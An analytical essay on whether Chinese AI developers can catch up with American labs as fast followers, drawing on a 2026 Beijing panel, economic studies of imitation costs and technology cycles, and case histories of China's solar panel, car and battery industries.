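# Chinese AI companies as fast followers: past cases of catch-up, cost advantages and self-improving AI

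## The claim that Chinese companies catch up once a method is proven

A fast follower is a firm that enters a field after another firm has proven a method, then competes by reproducing it quickly, more cheaply or better. Chinese manufacturers have built large industries this way. Chinese AI developers are now trying to do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, where American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead. People in the Chinese industry disagree about how far this approach can take them.

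Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a conference called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be a Chinese one in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent, thought the probability was quite high. He argued that whenever something is discovered, China replicates it very quickly and often does better in specific areas, as it has in manufacturing and electric cars, according to ChinaTalk's abridged English transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

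One of Yao's conditions concerned lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and are needed to mass-produce advanced chips. Chips largely determine a developer's compute, the amount of calculation available to train, test and run its models. Yao counted electricity and infrastructure among China's strengths, and chip production and the accompanying software among its weaknesses.

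His next condition was a better market among business customers. He said American firms pay more readily for software, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. In a second transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he explains why companies that come second struggle in this market. In his example, a well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, and somebody has to find and fix the failures. Companies will therefore pay a premium for the best model and little for the others.

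Yao thought the most important condition was a supply of people willing to bet on unproven ideas. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, is technically very hard, but everyone knows it can be done, and Yao was confident that Chinese teams could work out such methods within months. Nobody yet knows how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning (models that go on learning after their release), or whether they are possible, and he said people in China still prefer safer problems. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. His claim about catching up therefore covers only methods that are known to work, and he treated leadership as a separate matter that China had yet to settle.

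Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leading in three to five years at 20% and called even that very optimistic, partly because work for customers was using most of his team's compute. (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported "less than 20 percent", but both transcripts give 20%.) Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He pointed out that most of the leading American models were closed, so Chinese companies had little competition from their main rivals in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their success with these models had led some people to think that China had overtaken America.

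None of the panellists showed a calculation, and all of them had careers or companies at stake. The spread of their estimates is still informative, because people with much the same inside view of the industry gave answers ranging from "quite high" to one in five.

### Why following can cost less than leading

A pioneer spends much of its money on attempts that fail. A follower can see which attempt succeeded and skip the others, even if it has to work out every detail for itself. Knowing that something is possible also turns an open research question into an engineering project that a manager can budget for. Yao drew this distinction between pretraining and continual learning.

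Companies also gain experience through people and equipment. Yao had moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, recalls in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, an essay translated by Sinification, that Chinese internet companies of the 2010s built their AI on American chips from Nvidia and free American software such as Google's TensorFlow, so they did not need to develop either. In older industries, companies usually licensed technology. The Korean carmaker Hyundai signed a technology contract with Mitsubishi in 1973 and for years depended on it almost entirely for engines and transmissions.

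Industrial robots were largely an American invention, but they spread faster in Japan. On average, it took about 12 years for half of the large potential users in an American industry to begin using robots, compared with about eight years in Japan. Mansfield (1988) found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japan's later start accounted for the entire difference, because Japanese firms could draw on what others had already learned.

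The same article contains the closest historical parallel to Yao's claim. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 50 Japanese and 75 American firms in six industries about the time and money it took to bring new products and processes to market. Both groups agreed that the Japanese were faster and cheaper, but the Americans put the difference at 6% in time and 10% in cost, while the Japanese put it at 18% and 23%. Mansfield found that the Japanese advantage was very large for innovations built on technology from outside the firm and absent for those that grew out of a firm's own research, which is roughly what Yao said about China in Beijing.

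Mansfield's data on Japanese firms are relevant to Yao's worry about risk. These firms put about a third of their research money into entirely new products and processes, against almost half for American firms, so they still mainly improved existing ones. Yet by 1985 they were devoting roughly as large a share as the Americans to risky and long-term projects, whereas observers in the early 1970s had described Japanese research as mostly safe and short-term. A national preference for safe problems can evidently change within 15 years, though that may not be fast enough for AI.

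### What it costs to imitate

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981), the classic measurement of what a follower saves, uses data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the north-eastern United States. Imitation cost includes everything a rival had to spend to develop and introduce its own version legally: applied research, specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time runs from the beginning of the rival's research to the day its product went on sale. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so those figures come from experience. The figures for the other 14 are based on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

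On average, the imitator spent about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. The savings were real but smaller than talk of copying suggests. Mansfield later stressed in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the averages hide a wide spread. For about half of the products, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent.

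The time ratio compares the rival's development time with the inventor's, which is different from the lag between their products. Suppose a product took its inventor a year to develop and a rival starts work on the day it goes on sale. At the average ratio, the rival's version arrives a little over eight months later, and the inventor has had that time to work on a successor. This delay hardly matters in an industry where products last for decades, but it may decide who sells the best product where they last for months.

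For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original invention, even though the imitators had not made something better. In a substantial share of these cases, the innovator had a technological edge, often know-how from long and specialised experience with related products. Economists call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning what people and organisations know how to do but do not reveal in papers, patents or products. A rival can take a product apart and still not learn at what temperature the process fails, or which adjustments the engineers tried and abandoned.

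Patents were a weaker barrier. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition competitors could often work out quickly, and about 7% in electronics and machinery. Patenting would have helped imitators of two of the unpatented products, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

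Comparing research cultures, Yao described something close to tacit knowledge: the shared understanding that a research group takes time to build and that hardly appears in rankings. He said that OpenAI began working on these things in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023, and he thought much of the difference was only a matter of time. This is plausible if the leader's know-how stops growing while the follower builds its own, but if both learn at the same speed, the follower stays a year behind in experience.

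The 0.65 ratio from American chemicals and machinery should not be applied to language models, because the sample is small and more than four decades old, and software needs no pilot plant. The general pattern still applies. Imitation costs vary enormously and depend a good deal on know-how, and an imitator needs research ability of its own. Mansfield reported that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making new products quickly, even when they did not invent them. He saw research partly as a way to respond to rivals and improve on their results.

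### Technologies that go out of date quickly

Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, has spent much of his career studying which industries latecomers should enter. In *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, Lee (2013) argues for industries where technology quickly becomes obsolete, because newcomers there do not have to master what established firms control and new openings come along more often. In pharmaceuticals or machine tools, by contrast, old knowledge keeps its value, and most of it belongs to others.

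In *National Innovation Systems and Alternative Pathways for Latecomers*, Lee (2024) uses American patents from 32 economies to measure the length of technology cycles. The measure is based on the average age of the earlier patents that each patent cites, which indicates how much an invention relies on old knowledge. From 2008 to 2015, the relative cycle time was 0.84 for China, South Korea and Taiwan as a group, 1.11 for a group of mature economies including Germany and Britain, and 1.17 for a group that Lee regards as stuck at middle income, including Brazil, Mexico and Thailand. Income per head grew by 4.4% a year in the East Asian group and by 0.7% in the wider cluster that includes the stuck economies.

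Three economies are weak evidence for a general rule, and East Asia differs from Latin America in many other ways. Lee also describes another route, which Ireland, Spain, Singapore and Hong Kong took without specialising heavily in short-cycle technologies. But his reasoning is clear enough to apply to AI, where a leading model may keep its place for only a few months, and it implies that AI should suit latecomers well.

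Lee's work on individual firms fits Yao's claim less well. Lee (2024), in *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems*, compares three latecomers with the companies they overtook in sales: Samsung, which passed Sony in 2004; Hyundai, which passed Mitsubishi Motors in 2001; and the Chinese telecoms supplier Huawei, which passed Ericsson in 2012. All three began by learning from established firms. Huawei started out selling imported telephone switches, took one apart, and brought out its own in 1991, which it sold cheaply in rural areas that the multinationals neglected. But over time, each latecomer's patents cited its rival's patents less and its own more, and each was producing more patents than its rival well before passing it in sales, five years before in Huawei's case. Lee calls this a "catch-up paradox": a firm that only follows the leader's path stays behind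 unless it can move much faster, so to get ahead it has to find its own path. If he is right, quick replication can bring a company close to the leader but then stop being enough, which is also roughly where Yao's third condition comes in.

All such stories are skewed because people remember the followers that succeeded. Lee says he chose his three pairs because the latecomer had won, and argues that completed overtaking is so rare that these may be nearly all the cases. This lets him look for what the winners had in common, but not work out how many firms did the same things and failed. For whole economies, Lee cites a base rate from a study by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, which found that 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had reached high income about half a century later.

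Chinese lists of the country's successes usually include high-speed rail, 5G networks, mobile payments and electric cars. Huang cites the same examples as evidence that China is good at taking a technology "from 1 to 10" and weaker at going from 0 to 1. He also reports that his team spent two years interviewing research institutes and companies in two of China's richest industrial regions, where the prevailing view was that most Chinese industries are still at a medium level of technology. Yao's two examples are real, but he picked them after the result was known. A fair test has to include industries where Chinese firms had a proven method, plenty of money and a strong motive, and are still behind.

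### Two ways of being behind

The gap between leader and follower in AI is usually given in months. TIME, citing the research group Epoch AI, has put the average lag of Chinese language models behind American ones at seven months. Such a figure measures the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now, and it is always a forecast.

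*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares American models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. American models had reached that level some 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models at the time, was announced on 7 April and scored about 161. Extending past trends, scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach that score in late December 2026 and Chinese developers as a group to reach it in early March 2027.

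The analyst puts these waits at about 8.6 and 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview. Counted from the announcement of Kimi K3, they are a little over five months and a little under eight, so comparing published gaps requires checking which date each is counted from. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to who had which model when. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

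If leader and follower improve at the same steady rate, the two gaps are equal. When their speeds differ, so do the gaps, because the backward-looking gap depends on the leader's past speed and the forward-looking gap on the follower's future speed. If a follower is five points behind on some index and the leader has been gaining 20 points a year, the leader passed the follower's present level three months ago. If the follower gains ten points a year, it will need six months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader, at the same pace, will be ten points further on.

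A leading AI company can speed up its work in an unusual way, by using its own product. A model that writes more efficient code for a laboratory's experiments lets researchers run more of them on the same chips, and what they learn goes into the next model. In full recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. In partial forms, people stay in charge and AI takes over some of the steps. Yao told the Beijing panel that this had already begun. In Geopolitechs' rendering of his remarks, he said Anthropic's Claude was writing 95% of the code of its own project. He expected gradual evolution, while others expected a sudden leap. Lin thought automated AI researchers might not need models that learn by themselves, since training a model could become a standardised job.

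Lin's view is more favourable to followers, because they can copy a standardised job. If the best model instead gives its owner a head start on the next one, Lee's argument would be much weaker, since it depends on the leader's advantage becoming outdated along with its technology. Yao's industrial precedents cannot settle which will happen. A more efficient solar panel does not help its maker design the next one, so the leaders that Chinese firms were chasing in that industry did not have this kind of head start.

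## Solar panels, where followers took over the industry

The silicon solar cell was almost half a century old when Chinese companies began to make it for export. AT&T's Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical cell in 1954. It turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity and was far too expensive for ordinary use, so its first important customers were satellite builders. Japan started a state research programme on new energy sources in 1974, after the oil crisis, and began subsidising panels on household roofs in 1994. Sharp, Kyocera and Sanyo grew into some of the world's largest producers. In Australia, Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales built a silicon cell that reached 20% efficiency in 1985. In 1989 the group published the PERC design, which loses less energy at the back of the cell. Germany also had strong research institutes, but its largest contribution at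 this stage was a 2000 law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a generous fixed price for their electricity for 20 years.

Shi Zhengrong, who had earned his doctorate in Green's group, founded Suntech in Wuxi, near Shanghai, in 2001. Manufacturers like Suntech buy polysilicon (the purified raw material), slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into modules (panels). China already led the world in wafers, cells and modules by 2010, according to Canary Media's *China owns the solar supply chain, jeopardizing the energy transition*. In 2011 it shipped 63% of the world's modules. In 2022 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* that China's share of every stage, including polysilicon, exceeded 80%.

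China has kept its lead since then. In 2024 it supplied 80% of the world's modules and 90% of its wafers and polysilicon, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*, part of a March 2026 report. It also has 95% of the world's factory capacity for wafers, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026), which cites the same report. The IEA expects China's share to decline somewhat by 2030, to a little over 70% for modules, mainly because India and the United States are building more of their own.

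China therefore took at most nine years from Suntech's founding to lead in three of the four stages, and about 20 to dominate all of them. The times are much longer if counted from the early 1970s, when China was already making solar cells for its own satellites, or from 1954, when the method was first developed. Yao spoke of Chinese teams working out a known AI method within months, but no catch-up in the solar industry was that fast, and followers had decades to do it.

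### How know-how and money reached China

Shi brought home what he had learned at the university in Sydney and at a company trying to commercialise its research. Jianhua Zhao and Aihua Wang, who had built record-setting cells in Green's laboratory, also helped to found a manufacturer, China Sunergy, in Nanjing in 2004. Researchers like these brought know-how that published cell designs leave out.

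Much of the remaining know-how came with the machines. European and American suppliers, such as Centrotherm in Germany, sold furnaces, printers and whole production lines to anyone who could pay. A factory that bought a furnace also got a process the supplier had already tested, including the temperatures and timings that Mansfield's imitators often had to discover for themselves. Goodrich, Powell and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing*, argue that the technology spread mainly through such suppliers and through international research networks. They assumed that American and Chinese factories had access to the same technology and that most factories in both countries made off-the-shelf products.

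Chinese firms entered the industry by buying foreign equipment, then began to make the machines themselves. In 2012 some of their machines cost up to 90% less than those on the world market, although the best equipment for making cells still had to come from abroad. Ten years later, the world's ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China, according to the IEA.

The early customers were mostly European. Germany guaranteed prices for solar power, which German households paid for through their electricity bills, and this created a market that Chinese companies didn't have to build themselves. In 2010, China exported more than 90% of the panels it made. In 2011, Europe installed 70% of the world's new panels but made only 7%, while China installed 9%.

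Meeting this demand took capital, and the Chinese state helped provide it. Companies linked to the Wuxi city government put up most of Suntech's starting money. Goodrich and colleagues looked at 15 loans and bond deals made by ten Chinese solar manufacturers between 2008 and early 2012, worth more than $3.3 billion. The average interest rate after inflation was slightly below zero, compared with 1.7% on five deals made by three American manufacturers. These are small samples, but state-owned, state-controlled or other domestic banks made more than 98% of all loans in China, so officials had plenty of influence over who could borrow.

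As factories multiplied, makers of glass, frames and chemicals set up around them. A manufacturer with many specialised suppliers nearby could get materials for perhaps 5–15% less, and a very large one could negotiate a further discount. By 2012 a typical big Chinese factory could make 2,000 megawatts of panels a year, four times as much as a typical American one.

### The learning curve

Engineers describe the way costs fall as an industry gains experience with a learning curve:

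cost = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(-b)

Q is the total amount produced so far, C0 is the unit cost when that total was Q0, and b sets how steeply costs fall. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(-b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a common rule of thumb for solar panels, b is about 0.32. Three doublings multiply cumulative output by eight and unit cost by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so a panel that cost $100 to make would then cost about $51.

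The faster a producer grows, the sooner its cumulative output doubles. In the decade to about 2011, worldwide module shipments grew by 52% a year and shipments from China by 123%, according to Goodrich and colleagues. If shipments keep growing at a constant rate, cumulative output eventually grows at that rate too, so three doublings take about five years at the worldwide rate and a little over two and a half at China's.

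If each firm learned only from its own production, a newcomer with an eighth of the leader's experience would have nearly twice the leader's costs. But firms can also buy new equipment whose design reflects lessons from factories all over the world. Chinese firms could therefore start near the industry's current costs and then lower them further.

A learning curve does not prove that making more panels lowers their cost, because cheaper panels also sell better and changes in the price of silicon can shift costs in either direction. But PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on the industry's annual technology roadmap, reports that the historic curve has held despite the recent turmoil in the market.

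### Where the price advantage came from

Goodrich and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modeled every step in panel manufacturing. They used the model to calculate the lowest price at which a factory could cover its costs and give investors an adequate return. For the same standard panel in the first half of 2012, this price was $1.19 per watt in the United States and $0.91 in China, or 23% lower.

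| Source of the difference | Effect on China's advantage (US cents per watt) |
|---|---|
| Cheaper labour | +7 |
| Higher expected inflation | about −5 (by subtraction) |
| More expensive equity (shareholders' money) | −3 |
| Cheap land, factory space and electricity from provinces | +4 |
| Lower taxes | +1 |
| Cheaper debt | +1 |
| Larger factories | +8 |
| Cheaper materials from nearby suppliers | +6 |
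| Cheaper Chinese-made equipment | +9 |

Low wages helped Chinese solar firms, but inflation and wary shareholders cancelled out the benefit. Shareholders wanted a return of 22.5% from Chinese firms, against 12.3% from American ones. In the study, scale and suppliers account for 82% of China's net advantage and direct subsidies for 18%. The equipment figure is the least certain. Discounts on Chinese machines ranged from nothing to 90%, and the model uses an average of 50% because that best matched what Chinese companies reported spending on factories.

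Goodrich and colleagues concluded that China had built its advantage and that other countries could therefore match it. In their model, manufacturing costs in China were 24% below those in the United States. They calculated that with a more advanced cell, equally large factories and equally good suppliers, the gap would shrink to less than 4%, which is smaller than the cost of shipping panels across the Pacific. But the advantage proved very hard to copy once China had most of the factories. In 2022 the IEA still put the cost difference at 20% for the United States and 35% for Europe.

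The sources of the advantage may also have changed. Energy and labour now account for 65% of Europe's cost gap with China in the early stages of solar manufacturing, according to the IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding*. The older study looked at the United States and at complete panels, so the two findings are compatible. Making polysilicon takes a lot of electricity, and in 2022 most of the world's production used Chinese electricity that cost almost 30% less than the global industrial average.

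### Subsidies and dumping

Western manufacturers attributed China's low prices to unfair trade. They accused Chinese companies of relying on subsidies and of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. The US government upheld both complaints in 2012 and imposed duties, and the European Union followed in 2013. By 2022, countries had 16 duties and import taxes on parts of the solar supply chain, up from one in 2011.

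The cost model cannot show whether Chinese companies were dumping their products, because it calculates the price a Chinese factory would have to charge to stay in business, and a company that dumps charges less than that.

The 18% for subsidies is best read as a minimum. It covers cheap land, power, taxes and interest, but not the access to loans that a factory needs to become four times as large as its rivals. Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the indirect effect as large. Crediting the state with all eight cents in the row for larger factories would raise its share to almost half. *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supports this broader reading. It found that solar panels were the most subsidised industrial sector from 2005 to 2024, and that the scale of Chinese support helped to keep investment going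 regardless of market conditions.

Subsidies explain how Chinese companies grew so large better than they explain how those companies learned to make good panels. American companies also received public money. Solyndra, a California company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, made unconventional cylindrical panels and went bankrupt in 2011 as the price of ordinary silicon panels collapsed. Chinese subsidies went to companies making ordinary panels, which already worked, on machines that anyone could buy.

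### Winning without making money

Suntech had become the world's largest panel maker, but in March 2013 it failed to repay $541 million of bonds, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered insolvency proceedings. The German company Q-Cells, once the largest maker of solar cells, had become insolvent the year before.

The same thing is happening again on a larger scale. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as customers wanted, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* (2026), and the ten largest manufacturers lost $4.5 billion. Module prices have roughly halved since 2023. In *资金博弈光伏周期底部*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wei Zhongyuan (2026) found that 19 of 22 listed companies in the main supply chain lost money in the first nine months of 2026. Their combined net loss was 31.4 billion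 yuan, about $4.6 billion. Longi, one of the biggest, had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts had grown from 57% to 67% of its assets.

Wei traces the slump to an expansion that began in 2020 and continued after demand slowed. New solar installations in China were 54% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Several large manufacturers cut their losses sharply in the third quarter, though others did worse. Exports offer only limited relief. American tariffs, customs rules and a law against goods made with forced labour have largely closed the US market to Chinese panels, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. IEA PVPS, a research programme on solar power, reports that China also stopped refunding value-added tax on exported wafers, cells and modules in April 2026.

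Much of the gain has gone to people who buy electricity. The IEA credits Chinese policy with helping to cut the cost of solar power by more than 80% in about a decade. China got factories, jobs and large export revenues, but its manufacturers have struggled to make steady profits despite dominating the market. Price wars have also made steady profits difficult for Chinese AI developers.

### Why solar suited followers

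Solar technology changed slowly enough for a latecomer to learn it. PERC, the design from Sydney, became the industry standard only in the late 2010s, about 30 years after its publication. Most new factories now make more advanced cells, but these also have long histories outside China. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany developed one leading type, TOPCon, in the early 2010s, and Sanyo was selling another, the heterojunction cell, in the 1990s. Chinese companies greatly improved manufacturing, but for a long time they did not have to guess which kind of cell would work.

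Chinese solar companies could also buy the machines they needed, which advanced chipmakers in China often cannot do. Their customers cared mainly about the price per watt. A buyer with enough roof space can make up for slightly less efficient panels by installing a few more. Yao's business customers can't make up for a weaker AI model this way, because a second copy of a model that gets half its tasks wrong will mostly fail at the same ones.

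## Electric cars and batteries, and why combustion engines went differently

A carmaker that wants to catch up has to match its rivals on quality as well as price, because buyers can't make up for an unreliable engine by buying a second one. China has attempted this twice. From the 1980s it let foreign companies build combustion-engine cars with Chinese partners, who were supposed to learn from them. From 2001 it also backed electric cars, which hardly anyone was selling at the time. The first attempt created the world's largest car industry but left the big state-owned carmakers dependent on foreign designs. The second produced companies that compete with the best in the world, and these are the ones Yao was referring to in Beijing.

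### Trading the market for technology

China made about 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. To gain foreign know-how, its government offered access to its enormous market, a policy known as "trading market for technology". A foreign carmaker could build cars in China if it formed a joint venture with a Chinese company, which was always state-owned. American Motors set up the first one in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) describes how the early ventures mostly assembled imported kits, which let the foreign partners avoid a tariff of around 250%. In 1994 the government banned the kits, demanded local parts and research centres, and capped foreign ownership at 50%, a limit that lasted until 2022.

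The Chinese partners learned to manufacture cars but not to develop new ones. Volkswagen's venture in Shanghai made 60% of its Santana sedan locally by 1989 and 92% by 2000, according to Li and Lazonick. Yet the three largest ventures built the same three foreign models for almost two decades. When the Shanghai partner, SAIC, finally persuaded Volkswagen to jointly develop an updated Santana in 1995, Volkswagen did the work at its Brazilian subsidiary and let ten Chinese engineers take part. By the end of the 1990s, the big ventures had let their research departments decline.

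Li and Lazonick blame the control held by the foreign partners, who understood the technology and the market and kept Chinese managers and engineers away from anything that might turn them into competitors. The Chinese partners also had little reason to complain, because selling foreign designs was very profitable. Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, tested whether these profits held them back. When China introduced fuel-economy standards, carmakers had to adopt better technology or make worse cars. Those with joint ventures lowered the quality and price of their cars relative to Chinese firms without them. Howell attributes this to the risk that better cars of their own would take sales from the ones they built with their foreign partners.

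Chinese cars nevertheless became much more reliable. Bai and colleagues used surveys by the research company J.D. Power, which asked new owners in more than 50 Chinese cities what had gone wrong with their cars.

| Maker | Problems per 100 cars, 2001–2003 | Problems per 100 cars, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Their Chinese partners' own brands | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

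Bai and colleagues estimated how much the partners had learned from each other by checking whether they were good at the same things. For example, BMW's joint venture makes cars with strong engines, so they checked whether BMW's partner, Brilliance, also made better engines than other Chinese companies. The partners did have similar strengths, but this similarity accounted for only 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars. The figure leaves out what the whole industry learned from foreign companies. Engineers changed jobs and parts makers served several customers, so some of the know-how reached companies that had no joint venture.

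Several of those companies did better than the official champions. Geely, Chery and BYD started with small, cheap cars of poor quality and updated them often. Li and Lazonick quote the researcher Kaidong Feng, who calls this strategy "small steps, quick run". The three companies also hired engineers away from the state-owned carmakers and gave them more say over technology. But in 2013 they together made less than 8% of China's cars, and Western carmakers held 62% of the Chinese market as late as 2020, according to Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?*. After nearly four decades of access to a proven technology, Chinese companies were competent but did not lead the industry.

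### The bet on electric cars

In 1999 Wan Gang, a Chinese engineer and technology manager at Audi, brought a group of German car engineers to China. He then wrote proposals arguing that electric cars could help China's car industry leap forward (Caixin Global, 2007). Quartz reports that his idea of "leapfrogging" over combustion engines impressed China's cabinet. In 2001 the government began supporting electric vehicle research on a large scale through its 863 Program for advanced technology, and in 2007 it made Wan technology minister.

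In 2009 China began spending public money to put the cars on the road, through a programme called Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles. By the end of 2010 it covered 25 cities, six of which subsidised private buyers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Demand took much longer to grow. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which also have a combustion engine, made up only 5.8% of Chinese car sales in 2020, but 15.7% in 2021.

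The companies that benefited most were battery makers at least as much as carmakers. BYD began by making batteries in 1995 (bne IntelliNews, *China's BYD to leave Tesla in its wake after record EV sales*). Zeng Yuqun founded CATL, now the world's largest maker of car batteries, in 2011, after building a business in batteries for portable electronics.

In 2018 China also allowed Tesla, the leading electric carmaker, to build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, the first exception to the joint-venture rule for cars. Construction began in early 2019, according to Inside Story. Tesla came to buy most of the parts for its Chinese-made cars from local suppliers, which therefore had to satisfy Tesla's engineers.

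BYD almost caught Tesla in 2024, selling 1.76 million battery-electric cars to Tesla's 1.79 million. In 2025 BYD sold nearly 2.26 million while Tesla's sales fell to 1.64 million, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop* (2026). BYD would have passed Tesla even if Tesla's sales had not fallen. It took the lead 16 years after China's first big subsidy programme and 24 years after the Chinese government began its research push.

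### Why engine know-how lost its value

A good combustion engine depends on precise timing, tight seals, tough materials and a gearbox that suits it. Established carmakers had spent a century refining these things, and much of their knowledge was tacit, the kind that made some of the products Mansfield studied so expensive to imitate. An electric motor has far fewer moving parts and usually needs no gear changes. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) argues that the switch to electric cars drastically lowered the technological threshold for carmaking, so that even start-ups from the IT industry could do it. The electronics company Xiaomi launched its first electric car in 2024, soon after news broke that Apple was giving up on a similar project.

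The battery is usually the most expensive part of an electric car, and carmakers had no great lead in making batteries. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for consumer electronics in 1991, and Japanese and Korean companies dominated the business for years. Chinese battery makers still had to catch up with these companies, but their rivals had about two decades of experience rather than the century that carmakers had with combustion engines.

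Carmakers that work mainly with combustion engines still account for about 98% of combustion-car sales but only around 55% of electric-car sales, according to the IEA. They have lost much of their advantage, but not all of it, because electric cars also need safe bodies, good brakes, dealer networks and trusted brands, and established companies know a lot about these. They also had reason to move slowly, since they owned engine factories and every electric car they sold might replace a profitable combustion model. The Chinese partners in Howell's study had much the same incentive to protect their existing sales.

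### How the cars became cheap

*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that battery costs fell by more than 90% in about a decade, partly because manufacturers gained experience. It estimates that each doubling of experience in making batteries lowered costs by 9.2%, after accounting for general technical progress, factory size, material prices and experience in assembling electric cars. At that rate, a 90% fall would take about 24 doublings, so experience alone can't explain the decline.

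The choice of battery also mattered. Many Western carmakers use batteries containing nickel and often cobalt, which are expensive. Chinese companies instead widely use lithium iron phosphate, a material that researchers at the University of Texas described in 1997. It stores less energy for its weight, so a car needs a heavier battery to go as far. But the cells cost 32% less than nickel-based ones in 2023, according to ABI Research, and BYD puts them in all its cars.

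Battery factories are difficult to run well, and China's experience gives it an advantage. In its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), the IEA attributes more than 40% of the difference in battery production costs between China and Europe to manufacturing efficiency. Chinese battery makers also have suppliers of materials and components nearby and a huge number of cars to supply. Some of China's largest electric-car factories can produce more than a million cars a year, which spreads the cost of buildings and machines over many cars.

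The government steered this demand towards Chinese suppliers. From 2016 to 2019, an electric car qualified for subsidies only if its battery came from an approved company, according to Shanjun Li, one of Barwick's co-authors. The rule helped CATL and BYD grow quickly, and their costs fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung, according to Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. The rule left consumers and foreign suppliers worse off. Barwick and colleagues calculate that it would have made China as a whole worse off if introduced five years later. Protection was useful while Chinese companies were still catching up and could gain experience in a growing market.

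### Taking a BYD apart

In 2023 the Swiss bank UBS dismantled a BYD Seal, an electric sedan similar to Tesla's Model 3, to study its technology, suppliers and costs. UBS's *Will Chinese electric vehicles (EVs) win globally?* (2023) estimates that BYD made about 75% of the car itself, compared with 46% for the Model 3 and 35% for Volkswagen's ID.3.

Zhang (2023), in *BYD Seal Has 35% Cost Edge Over European EVs, UBS Report Says*, reports UBS's estimates that the Seal was 15% cheaper to make than the Tesla Model 3 and had a 35% cost advantage over European electric cars, or 25% after tariffs and freight. TechNode (2023) instead describes the 25% as the advantage BYD would keep if it built the car in Europe. The estimates cover a single model, and nobody outside BYD can check them against the company's accounts.

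The teardown also showed that BYD had saved money by using the top of the battery pack as the floor of the car, which removes a layer of metal, according to InsideEVs' *Wall Street Analysts Tear Down BYD Seal, Say Tesla Should Worry*. UBS found the Seal's electric system competitive but towards the lower end of the range, and considered Tesla's the best. BYD had therefore become cheaper than Tesla before it matched Tesla's technology in every respect.

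Rhodium Group compared the same two models more recently, using company accounts and detailed parts lists. It estimates that BYD spends about $4,700 less per car than Tesla, or roughly 15% of the Model 3's price. Both cars are made in Chinese factories, so China's lower wages can't explain the difference.

| Source of BYD's advantage over Tesla in China | Saving per car |
|---|---|
| Making more parts itself | $2,369 |
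| Lower research and administrative costs | $1,719 |
| Government grants | $292 |
| Paying suppliers later | $214 |
| Unpaid licence fees | about $50 |
| Cheap loans | $12 |

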